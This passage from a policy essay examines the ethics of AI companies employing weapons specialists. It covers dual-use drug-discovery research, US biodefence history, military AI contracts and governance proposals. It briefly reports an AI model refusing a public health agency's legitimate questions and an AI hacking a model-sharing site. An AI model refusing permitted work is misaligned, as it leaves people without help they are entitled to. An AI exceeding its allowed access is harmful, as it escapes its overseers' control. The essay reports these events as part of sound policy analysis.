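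In *The Case Against Weapons Research*, Forge (2014) argues that weapons research produces practical knowledge in the form of designs, and that a design outlasts the war that prompted it, so its designers can't know who will use it or for what. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb learned this quite quickly. Many had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Richard Feynman, as Bostrom relates, still thought this had been a good reason to start, but believed he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose the war. In one version of his argument, Forge allows weapons research if there is strong assurance that the results will serve only as a just means in a just cause, but very little research could meet that condition.

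The main argument doesn't apply to most of the specialists at AI companies. Forge defines weapons research as work aimed at designing a new or improved weapon, or the equipment needed to use one. A chemist who grades a model's answers or writes rules for a filter isn't designing weapons or such equipment, and her purpose is to keep people from getting the means to do harm.

His point about time comes closer to applying, because it depends on what the work leaves behind. A threat model that runs from ingredients to a finished weapon is practical knowledge too. A company may write one in 2026 for a good reason and still have it on a server in 2046, under different owners and a different government. But a threat model of an old weapon mostly arranges what some people already know, whereas a new design adds to it. Unlike an engineer whose rifle is already in production, the company can also delete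 its work, though that won't help if somebody has made a copy.

The argument applies most strongly to a tester who trains a model to be better at a dangerous task. She doesn't design a weapon herself, but the model could help someone else design one, and it would work just as well for someone who stole it. Forge would presumably ask what assurance she has about its future uses. Her own good character would not be enough. She would need safeguards such as a set date on which the company will destroy the model and someone outside the team to check that it has.

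### The drug company and the 40,000 molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, demonstrated a danger in order to warn about it. The firm uses AI to design molecules that might become medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the firm to a conference to discuss how such software could be misused. The firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that they had never considered this possibility before, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

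The software normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but for the conference, the researchers set it to generate them instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

The researchers published an account in 2022 with two co-authors who knew the field of weapons control. Spiez reviewed the article before they submitted it. The researchers withheld details of the method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins adds that the company made and tested none of the molecules and didn't investigate whether anyone could make the new ones. It stopped once the software had rediscovered a known agent, which was enough to show that the approach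 worked. The company refused emailed requests for the list of molecules.

One co-author, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work could be a useful "springboard for policy development". Her university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), called the work a wake-up call for drug companies. The researchers briefed the White House, and Ekins also reports an invitation to speak at the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague and a phone call from the FBI.

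Others thought the researchers had frightened people unnecessarily. In *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* (Asimov Press), Chris Bassil points out that a molecule designed on a computer still has to be made, and that it may be unstable or need ingredients and equipment that are hard to get. These obstacles help to explain why AI hasn't produced many breakthrough drugs, and Bassil expects them to hold back poisons too, at least in the near term. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and observes that the world already has enough of them.

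If the sceptics are right, the article gave attackers very little, but its warning was also less urgent than the headlines suggested. In Bostrom's terms, the cuts dealt with the data hazard but left the idea hazard. The idea was the whole point of the warning and simple enough to state in a sentence, so the only way to remove it was to drop the article. The emails show that the article also drew attention to the molecules, though some of the senders were no doubt just curious.

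Ekins himself has become less sure about the publication. In later slides, he credits it with getting more people to discuss dual use, but also asks whether it should have happened at all. He now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such a project, and planning what to share.

The case supports hiring specialists, because the company's software could already do this and nobody there had noticed until an outsider who worked on chemical weapons asked. But it also shows why a specialist needs to decide in advance how much proof is enough. Ekins says that firms in his industry are under pressure to make the molecules their software proposes and show that they work. A company that did the same in a safety test would end up with a chemical weapon.

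### Studying attack in order to defend

Governments have much longer experience with this problem. In 1942 a committee of American scientists advised that preparing a defence against biological weapons obviously "necessitates a knowledge of the offense". British officials went further and held that studies of attack were worthless until they were completely realistic. In *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, Okutani (2007) describes how, once the committee had decided that biological warfare was probable, the planners stopped asking how likely it was and concentrated on what it could do.

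The Allies had little intelligence about their enemies, so they assumed that Germany and Japan were working on whatever the Allies themselves thought feasible. In fact, Germany had no such programme, and Japan's used different methods. By the end of the war, the American programme had cost more than $44 million and was far larger and more sophisticated than anything the enemy had.

During the war, American and Canadian scientists developed a vaccine against rinderpest, a cattle disease, without first working out how an enemy might spread it. They considered rinderpest as a weapon only after they had solved the main problems of protecting cattle. Theirs was the only successful vaccine the wartime programme produced, so the committee's rule was less obviously right than it had sounded.

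After the war, many of the scientific advisers wanted to close the programme or limit it to medicine. In 1949 a new committee mostly recommended better medical and civil defences. A year later the military decided to build biological weapons instead, on the theory that the ability to strike back would deter an attack. Hundreds of tests followed before President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969. Research that began as a study of the threat had turned into weapons development, although that took a war, a rival superpower and a decision by the armed forces. An AI company has no comparable reason to want a chemical weapon, but it could come to value a model's skill at dangerous chemistry for other reasons, such as the chance to sell it to a defence ministry.

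The argument revived after the anthrax letters of 2001, when the US government sharply increased spending on biodefence and set up a centre to study biological threats in the laboratory, a practice known as threat characterisation. The New York Times had just revealed three secret American projects. One rebuilt a Soviet-designed germ bomblet, another aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant bacterium that Russian scientists had described, and the third tested whether somebody could set up a small production plant unnoticed. Officials said all three were defensive. Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* in 2004 that if Iran had done the same in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons.

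Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological weapons, thought the new centre's approach was mistaken. The centre assumed terrorists had advanced skills that they lacked and weren't likely to acquire soon. It also relied on scientists to predict what an enemy would invent, but experts tend to imagine that others will solve a problem the way they would, which was roughly the mistake of 1942. And because other countries judge a programme by what it could do rather than by what its owners say, they might respond with secret programmes of their own.

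The second of these criticisms applies most directly to AI companies. A chemist with a doctorate and eight years in a defence laboratory may write a threat model that assumes the attacker thinks as she does. A real attacker might take a clumsier route that she would never consider, and the company would then be guarding a document full of sensitive knowledge that protected it against the wrong person. The investigators partly remedy this by reading real conversations. Tucker's point about suspicion may also apply. If a foreign government learns that an American company is training a model on weapons problems, with help from the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile, it cannot easily tell that the purpose is to build a filter.

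Officials replied that they couldn't prepare for threats they didn't understand. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the threat programme at the Department of Homeland Security, said that its scientists would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies. They might do so only when validated information suggested that somebody else already had, and that existing defences might fail. Petro and Carus (2005) argued more broadly, in *Biological threat characterization research*, that a government needs experimental data to find out which threats are real, because intelligence about biological weapons is often vague or late and advances in biology keep adding possible threats.

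This answers the complaint about imaginary threats well, because an experiment can also show that a threat is imaginary. If a model fails to help anybody in a test, the company may avoid building a filter that blocks thousands of students. But Petro and Carus also thought such research would need strict procedures to keep it legal. The department reviewed every project at the new centre before it began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), although critics objected that the reviewers were the department's own senior officials.

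Enemark accepts that there may be a strong ethical case for studying a specific threat, because scientists who know about one could hardly justify doing nothing. He objects to work that goes further, and concludes that American threat assessment made attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately spreading disease. That conclusion is hard to test because many other things affect whether anyone attacks. But Parker's rule and Enemark's distinction have similar implications, and a company could follow both by starting with what its model can already do and requiring a separate justification for creating anything worse.

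Tucker thought the greatest danger was that the new germs and knowledge would leak, and history suggested that a trusted insider was a more likely culprit than a burglar. The case against Bruce Ivins, four years later, seemed to support his view. Elisa Harris (2008), an arms control expert writing in the New York Times, noted that the anthrax powder came from a formulation first made at the army's biodefence centre, and warned that the programme "risks creating the very threat it is meant to fight".

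The Ivins case is powerful evidence that a defensive programme can arm an attacker, but Ivins had access to anthrax as well as knowledge of it, while a chemist at an AI company works at a computer. The expansion of biodefence also drew thousands of scientists into dangerous work, and by June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. AI companies hire far fewer specialists, and most of them learned about weapons elsewhere. Hiring them does less to increase the number of people who could build a weapon than to give those people access to new material, including threat models, answer keys and perhaps a model that never refuses.

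Tucker still supported biodefence. He proposed drugs that work against many diseases, and laboratories that could develop a treatment within weeks of a new germ's appearance, because neither requires anyone to invent the germ first. Vetting users is a rough equivalent for AI companies, since it doesn't require anyone to write down the best way to make a weapon.

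## The objection that the threat is exaggerated and the hiring is self-serving

Critics who worry about leaks assume that a model could give a weapon-maker real help. Other critics doubt that it could. If they are right, an attack with a model's help is very unlikely, and a company that hires chemists and nuclear physicists gains little except good publicity.

### Doubts about the nuclear safeguards

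Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry. In 2020 and 2021 she was a safety engineer at OpenAI, which was then working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool, Codex.

In 2025 Khlaaf told WIRED that the nuclear filter Anthropic had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration rested on an unsubstantiated assumption that a model could become good at nuclear weapons without being trained on sensitive nuclear material. Governments keep much of that material secret, so it is presumably missing from the text that companies collect. If the agency's testers questioned a model trained without it and got no alarming answers, that wouldn't prove their questions were thorough, because the model might not have learned anything dangerous.

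Khlaaf also worried about the companies seeking government data. A company that offers to guard nuclear secrets has a reason to ask for some of them, and she doubted that largely unregulated private firms should have such material. Contracts made public in September 2026 partly support her worry. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed with the US Defense Department in 2025. All four contain an "information sharing" provision that lets data, including sensitive defence data, pass in both directions. The agreements show that AI companies can get government data without making any argument about safety, though they are separate from the nuclear agency's work on the filter and don't show that anybody gave a company bomb designs.

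Anthropic told WIRED that much of its safety work is meant to prepare for risks that future models may bring, and that the nuclear filter is an example. This is a sensible reason to start early, since such a filter takes a long time to prepare, but no test of today's model can refute it. A company could partly address this problem by saying in advance what a model would have to do for the threat to be real, and what the company would conclude if several generations of models failed to do it.

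Khlaaf's assumption is also somewhat doubtful, because models acquire abilities that nobody set out to teach them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to the company's description in Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's publication on world affairs. It could hardly have copied that skill from a document. But a model can't test a warhead the way it can run an attack on a computer and see at once whether it worked. Building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply.

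Her objection is much weaker in biology, where models can learn most of the useful knowledge from published papers. Someone could accept everything she says about warheads and still want AI companies to employ biologists.

### Danger as advertising

Most manufacturers don't like to call their products dangerous, but AI companies can benefit from doing so because they sell the ability to do difficult things. A company that needs a weapons expert to supervise its model's chemistry is also telling investors that the model is very good at chemistry.

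Silicon Canals, a technology news site, applied this argument to the chemical weapons job in March 2026. It called Anthropic's reputation for safety a competitive asset that attracts researchers, investors and partners, and argued that hiring a weapons expert signals seriousness in a way that a policy paper can't. It added that none of this requires malice or hypocrisy. This is plausible, but the site offered no evidence that the advertisement had attracted any customers or investors.

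Some critics think the companies also want influence over the rules. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Suppose a law made every developer employ weapons specialists and run tests that cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Lawmakers would also need advice on what the tests should cover, and many of the people qualified to give it would work for the companies being tested.

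AI companies do spend money on politics. Anthropic, for example, helps fund Public First, a political committee that lobbies for AI safety regulation (The Intercept, 2026). But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would probably support such a group too, so the donation is weak evidence of its motives. If Anthropic was trying to win over Washington by frightening people, it has not worked. By the spring of 2026 the company was suing the federal government, which had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude.

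### What sincere precaution would cost

Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a worried company would advertise for a chemical weapons expert nine times out of ten, and a company that only wanted attention would do so eight times out of ten. The advertisement should then raise our odds that the company is worried by only an eighth (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125). Something the worried company would do half the time, and the other only one time in twenty, would multiply the odds by ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advertising a job with a salary of $285,000 is weak evidence of worry and why more expensive actions are stronger evidence.

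Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse include classifiers that make some models noticeably more expensive to run, and the first biology filter on Fable 5 annoyed paying customers. A company that only wanted to look careful could have built a cheaper filter, since few outsiders can check one. Fear of lawsuits might explain the expense as well as conscience does, but even that fear would mean the company believes the danger is real.

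Other sacrifices are less relevant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the company's estimate is right, that is a lot of money, but giving it up is evidence about Anthropic's view of China.

In the best-known delayed launch, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous, and gave it only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with extra safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain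 in finding flaws was unclear. So Anthropic had not invented the danger. But calling a model too dangerous to release is also very good advertising, and the delay for the general public lasted about two months.

If warnings are advertisements, as the sceptics say, then a company that reports its model is dangerous isn't admitting anything against its own interest. It would have to publish something that makes the model look weak or the safeguards look bad. OpenAI reported a weak result in 2024, when its trial found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage to people planning a biological threat. Anthropic reported a flaw in safeguards when it admitted that no classifier can reliably identify intent in advanced biology. These are real admissions, but companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't know what they left out.

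A prospectus, which a company writes for people who may buy its shares, is a little better in this respect because misleading investors is illegal. Overton (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s prospectus* that the company's prospectus reveals the limits of its safeguards and of human oversight in war. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of to protect the company, so the warnings may reflect caution about lawsuits more than its scientists' findings.

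It may be more useful to ask what changes after a specialist arrives. Sarah Yager, whom OpenAI hired in June 2026 to lead its work on human rights, at first suspected that the company wanted her as a "branding exercise", according to *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026). She took the job after talking to employees. She then brought in international experts to enter prompts about high-stakes situations, and engineers adjusted the models in response. This is her own account, given at a conference while she worked for OpenAI, but outsiders can at least partly check whether a product has changed, unlike a motive. Among the weapons jobs, the nearest equivalent is probably the rewritten biology filter on Fable 5.

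### Selling to armed forces

The charge of inconsistency is easier to document, because companies that hire specialists to keep weapons away from their users also sell their models to armies.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. It has since made a deal with Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons, and signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Google dropped a similar pledge in 2025. The four contracts in Biddle's report are for tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". In February 2026 OpenAI extended its contract to classified networks and agreed that its engineers could work alongside combat commands.

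Biddle also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

Some of the military's demands conflicted with the aims of a weapons specialist's work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, but OpenAI says it was a draft that the company rejected, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract. The document doesn't mention chemistry or biology, but a specialist who can explain why a model refuses a question could also help engineers make it answer. It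 therefore matters who inside the company can use her work.

OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei has in effect made the marketing charge himself, calling OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo that The Decoder quotes. He had just lost the Pentagon's business, so he was not a neutral critic. DW reported that in May the Defense Department signed agreements with seven firms, including Google and OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" of their models on classified networks. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who had campaigned against the deal inside Google, gave the deal as his reason for leaving.

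### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was not among the seven firms, but it wasn't a pacifist either. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The rules for the military's version were looser than the public's and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal court's ruling on the dispute. (The Trump administration uses the older name for the Defense Department.)

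In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's spokesman said it wanted to do neither. Officials objected in principle to a supplier setting limits, and told Axios that the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company.

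On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI signed its own classified deal.

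The courts have disagreed about what followed. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a panel of judges in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under another law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had meanwhile been preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

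This is the most expensive stand any of these companies has taken. Anthropic told the court that it feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue, and $1 billion would pay more than 3,500 chemical weapons managers for a year. It had also heard Hegseth's threat before it refused. The episode is fairly good evidence that the company will pay for some of its principles, but poor evidence that the chemical weapons threat is real, because the dispute was about something else.

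It also shows how narrow those principles are. Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He objects that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight doesn't exist yet, and he offered to help improve the technology. American forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Amodei confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection. A company with these views doesn't contradict itself by supplying an army, though its job advertisements alone might give a different impression of it.

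The specialists' safeguards barely apply to the military's use of Claude. Anthropic can't see what the military asks, and the monitoring on the military's version can't stop an answer. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. The company's classifiers and investigators therefore can't do the work they do on the public version, so Anthropic has to rely on the model's training and its contract with the military.

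Anthropic's safeguards have even counted against it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit listed the blocks on making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, and treated past refusals of government requests as support for the finding that Claude was a risk. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused to answer some of its questions. Some of those questions may well have been about dangerous diseases, given the agency's work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that anyone at the agency was unhappy with the result.

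The dispute also reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency behind the nuclear filter, which issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in early March. The orders held until a judge suspended the ban later that month. A company that relies on the government for expertise can therefore lose access to it over a separate issue, in this case surveillance.

### Banned weapons and lawful arms

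A defender of the companies can reply that treating the two kinds of weapon differently isn't inconsistent. Nearly every country has given up chemical and biological weapons by treaty, partly because they are so hard to confine to soldiers, while any state may lawfully own rifles and missiles.

This works well for the chemist and the biologist. Nobody may lawfully build chemical or biological weapons, so an army has no better claim to their help than a terrorist does. It works less well for radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic's partner on the filter maintains the United States' nuclear arsenal, and high explosives are ordinary military supplies, so for these the company distinguishes mainly between customers.

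For its conventional weapons job, Anthropic wants someone who has worked in a military research laboratory, a defence agency or a company that builds weapons, and would like experience with guidance systems, explosives or arms export controls. The manager has to write rules that work across different countries' laws. Treaties will settle few of the cases, because the software that steers a drone to a target may be much the same as the software that steers one over a wheat field. The manager will often have to ask who wants the help and why, much as an export official does before licensing a sale. This isn't hypocritical, but it means that a private company is deciding who may have help with lawful weapons.

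"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that the Defense Department can change its own policies whenever it likes, though not the law. Anthropic doesn't treat legality as enough, since Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. So the company can't defend its other military work merely by saying it is legal. It has to argue that the work is good, or at least does more good than harm.

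Khlaaf doesn't want companies to make that judgement. She told The Intercept that states ultimately have the duty to set limits on warfare, and that it is worrying to see private corporations do so. The Pentagon would agree, for different reasons. But if companies shouldn't restrain the armies they supply, it is hard to blame those that supply them without restraints. A critic who finds both approaches unacceptable should probably ask companies not to sell to armies at all.

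Lawful weapons can also cause harm on the same scale as banned ones. Forlini cites a CNN report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of a false intelligence report written by AI. The weapons would have been lawful, but an attack could have started a war between two nuclear powers. A company that employs chemists because it fears mass casualties has the same reason to worry about how its military customers use its model.

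Anthropic also supplies an army, but that does not make the chemist's filter any less effective at stopping Claude from helping terrorists. The inconsistency matters more to the chemist, who may be taking the job to keep weapons out of people's hands. Before she signs a contract, she would do well to ask whether the teams that serve the military can use her tests, and whether she could refuse to let them.

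## Whether the work belongs to governments rather than companies

Governments decide who may store anthrax, enrich uranium or buy the ingredients of nerve gas. When they make mistakes, voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. An AI company that decides which questions about anthrax its model will answer is also making a judgement about public safety, but the public has much less control over the company. The Irish Times' *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* (2026), an opinion article, argued that individual companies shouldn't decide how armies use AI. Some people would say the same about weapons filters, and would rather have weapons specialists work for the state.

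### What a company lacks

Suppose a stricter weapons filter would prevent one attack in fifty years but turn away 10,000 students a year. A chemist can help estimate both numbers, but she can't determine from chemistry how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent an attack. In a democracy, we usually leave that kind of decision to people we can vote out.

A company also loses money when it delays a model. Miller and Selgelid expected private firms to be less reluctant than universities to pursue dangerous research, because firms exist to make a profit and the ethics committees that review academic projects usually don't review theirs. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing and that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity, months before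 its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That case was about hacking, but a biologist who wanted another month of tests would presumably face the same pressure to release the model.

Most of this research happens out of public view. Miller and Selgelid see one advantage in this secrecy, because terrorists can't use a dangerous discovery that a firm keeps to itself. But outsiders then can't tell how dangerous the firm's research is.

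Companies also can't see secret intelligence about who is trying to build which weapons. *Governance of dual-use research* (Selgelid, 2009) gives the example of the Australian mouse virus research. The obvious fear was that somebody would use the same technique on smallpox. To judge how likely that was, the scientists and their editors needed to know whether terrorists could get hold of smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet stocks. Detailed information about that was classified, and they had no clearance. A company's biologist is often in the same position. She can tell whether a model's answer would work, but not whether any group is looking for it. Even if she kept her clearance from an earlier job, it would only make her eligible to see secrets that her present work requires.

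This seems to be the hardest of the four problems for a company to solve alone. The company could choose to adopt stricter rules about profit and publish more of its results, but only a government can brief it on secret intelligence.

Governments have weaknesses of their own. Selgelid expects scientists to favour science over security because of their profession, and security officials to favour security over science for the same reason. Officials may also know too little science to see what they would lose by suppressing a result.

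### Five ways to divide the decision

Miller and Selgelid compare five arrangements for dual-use biology, from leaving everything to the individual scientist to giving the government the final word.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides what to publish | Compulsory rules | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's own discretion | The researcher | Researchers and editors | None | Reject |
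| Institutional control | A university committee, or the company itself | Researchers and editors, or the company itself | Physical security | Reject |
| Institutional and government control | A university committee, or the company itself | Researchers and editors, or the company itself | Physical security, licences, staff vetting and training | Accept |
| Independent authority | Scientists, security experts and ethicists outside both government and the laboratory | The same authority | Similar rules, plus a binding code of conduct | Accept |
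| Government control | The government | The government | Physical security, licences, staff vetting and training | Reject |

They oppose leaving the decision to individual scientists, partly because scientists have sometimes behaved terribly when unsupervised, as in the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Institutional control is better, but it does nothing to keep dangerous people out of laboratories or dangerous equipment out of the wrong ones. They object to government control on the grounds that governments tend to overrate security and extend their own power. A government may also want dangerous research to go ahead in secret, which can look to other countries like a weapons programme.

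They accept the two remaining arrangements and don't choose between them. The independent authority deals better with conflicts of interest, and its members would include people with the highest feasible clearance. But it would cost more and might deter researchers from important subjects, because a committee could forbid them to publish the results of years of work.

American AI companies mostly operate under something like institutional control. Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves which weapons tests to run, what the results mean and how much to publish, although state and European laws add some duties. In September 2026 they signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for independent audits and a board committee at each company to review that company's controls. President Trump called the commitment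 "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

Outside review can have little effect when the reviewers cannot enforce their decisions. In 2005 an American advisory board examined a paper on rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus and voted unanimously that the journal *Science* should publish it. The editor-in-chief later wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted no.

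Washington has also gone to the other extreme. In mid-June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The two models, among America's most capable, were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved them one at a time.

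Within a few months, the United States used versions of two arrangements that Miller and Selgelid reject, and neither of the two they accept. Some of the companies have asked for something closer to the middle. Anthropic wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block high-risk models. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. Such a body would need careful design, because critics say big companies like rules their smaller rivals can't afford, but that concern doesn't justify leaving the decisions with the companies.

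### The Asilomar principles

On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, think tanks, governments, national laboratories and the AI industry met at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies organised the meeting. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and many people still regard that meeting as a model of scientists restraining themselves.

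*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, most of them addressed to governments or to everybody. For example, they would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and protect nuclear and biological facilities from attacks that use AI.

The fourth principle gives developers a "special responsibility" to help foresee the risks their products create. They should assess a model's new capabilities before releasing it, consider whether these could make weapons easier or more tempting to acquire, and support stronger oversight as the risk grows. Companies' legal and financial obligations should also reflect the priority of preventing extinction.

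The conference's secretariat adopted the principles after listening to the discussions. The participants didn't vote on them, and attending didn't commit any company to following them. The principles also don't specify what a model must be able to do before a company should hold it back, which is the question a weapons specialist would most want answered.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that it takes experts on weapons and conflict to judge when it creates a concrete danger. Suppose a model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting jumps from 40 to 70 percent. An engineer can see that the model has improved, but someone who has run such a laboratory can say whether the problems it has just learned to solve are the ones that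 usually stop amateurs.

This is a good argument for involving weapons experts, but a company can do that by hiring some. The argument for having experts outside the company depends on another of the organisers' claims, that the industry has often failed to restrict its own valuable models. An employee who finds a danger in a model has to persuade people who will lose money if they restrict it.

Herzog and colleagues therefore propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Such decisions are now mostly improvised, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public the day before the conference began. The forum could let participants agree on definitions and get to know one another before an emergency.

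Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity chief, gives an example of why it helps to agree on triggers for action in advance. In 2023 he learned that bird flu had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had agreed beforehand that the sign of a pandemic would be sustained spread between people, and hospital records from the area showed nothing unusual. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi argues that nobody has set such triggers for AI and biology. He complains that the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that sounds much like the September commitment, leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

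He proposes three triggers, each with its own response. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert. In response, independent testers would have to examine models before release. The second is an order for a dangerous genetic sequence that an AI designed, and the third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. A forum of specialists could debate triggers like these far more usefully than risk in general.

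The forum's main weakness would be any AI developer that didn't join. In the early days of atomic physics, Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep discoveries about the nuclear chain reaction secret, but other physicists made similar discoveries and published them. A forum that included every big American AI laboratory could have the same problem with a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

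### Who employs the experts

An independent authority, a standing forum and a government testing office would all need chemists, biologists and nuclear physicists who understand weapons, and there aren't many. The ordinary American civil service scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while Anthropic's chemical weapons post starts at $245,000. The national laboratories can pay more because contractors run them, but they would struggle to match Anthropic's best-paid weapons posts.

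The companies prefer people with government laboratory experience or an active clearance, which is good evidence that they are trying to recruit from government. It doesn't show how many specialists have left, or that they left for the money. Some applicants may be retiring, and others may have lost their jobs.

The US government has made some weapons specialists easier to recruit. In February 2025, according to press reports, the administration dismissed about 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, then tried to rehire most of them within days. The commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026) warned that the country was losing expertise it needed for AI safety and had to start rebuilding it immediately.

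If the specialists were preventing attacks in their government jobs, the earlier comparison of risks must subtract what the country loses when they leave. One chemist's departure from a large laboratory probably does very little harm. But if ten companies each hire two people from an office of thirty, the office may stop working properly, even though every company made a reasonable decision. With the illustrative starting figures, the loss would outweigh the benefit of hiring them only if it exceeded half a percentage point.

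Governments could keep scarce specialists without forbidding anybody to change jobs. They could pay them more, or lend them to companies for a year or two. A government can also employ such people to work on AI itself, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists had too few employers, and tens of thousands of them had salaries that were unpaid or nearly worthless. Western officials in the 1990s feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire some of them. Paying them to do harmless work at home seemed cheaper than facing the weapons they might build abroad.

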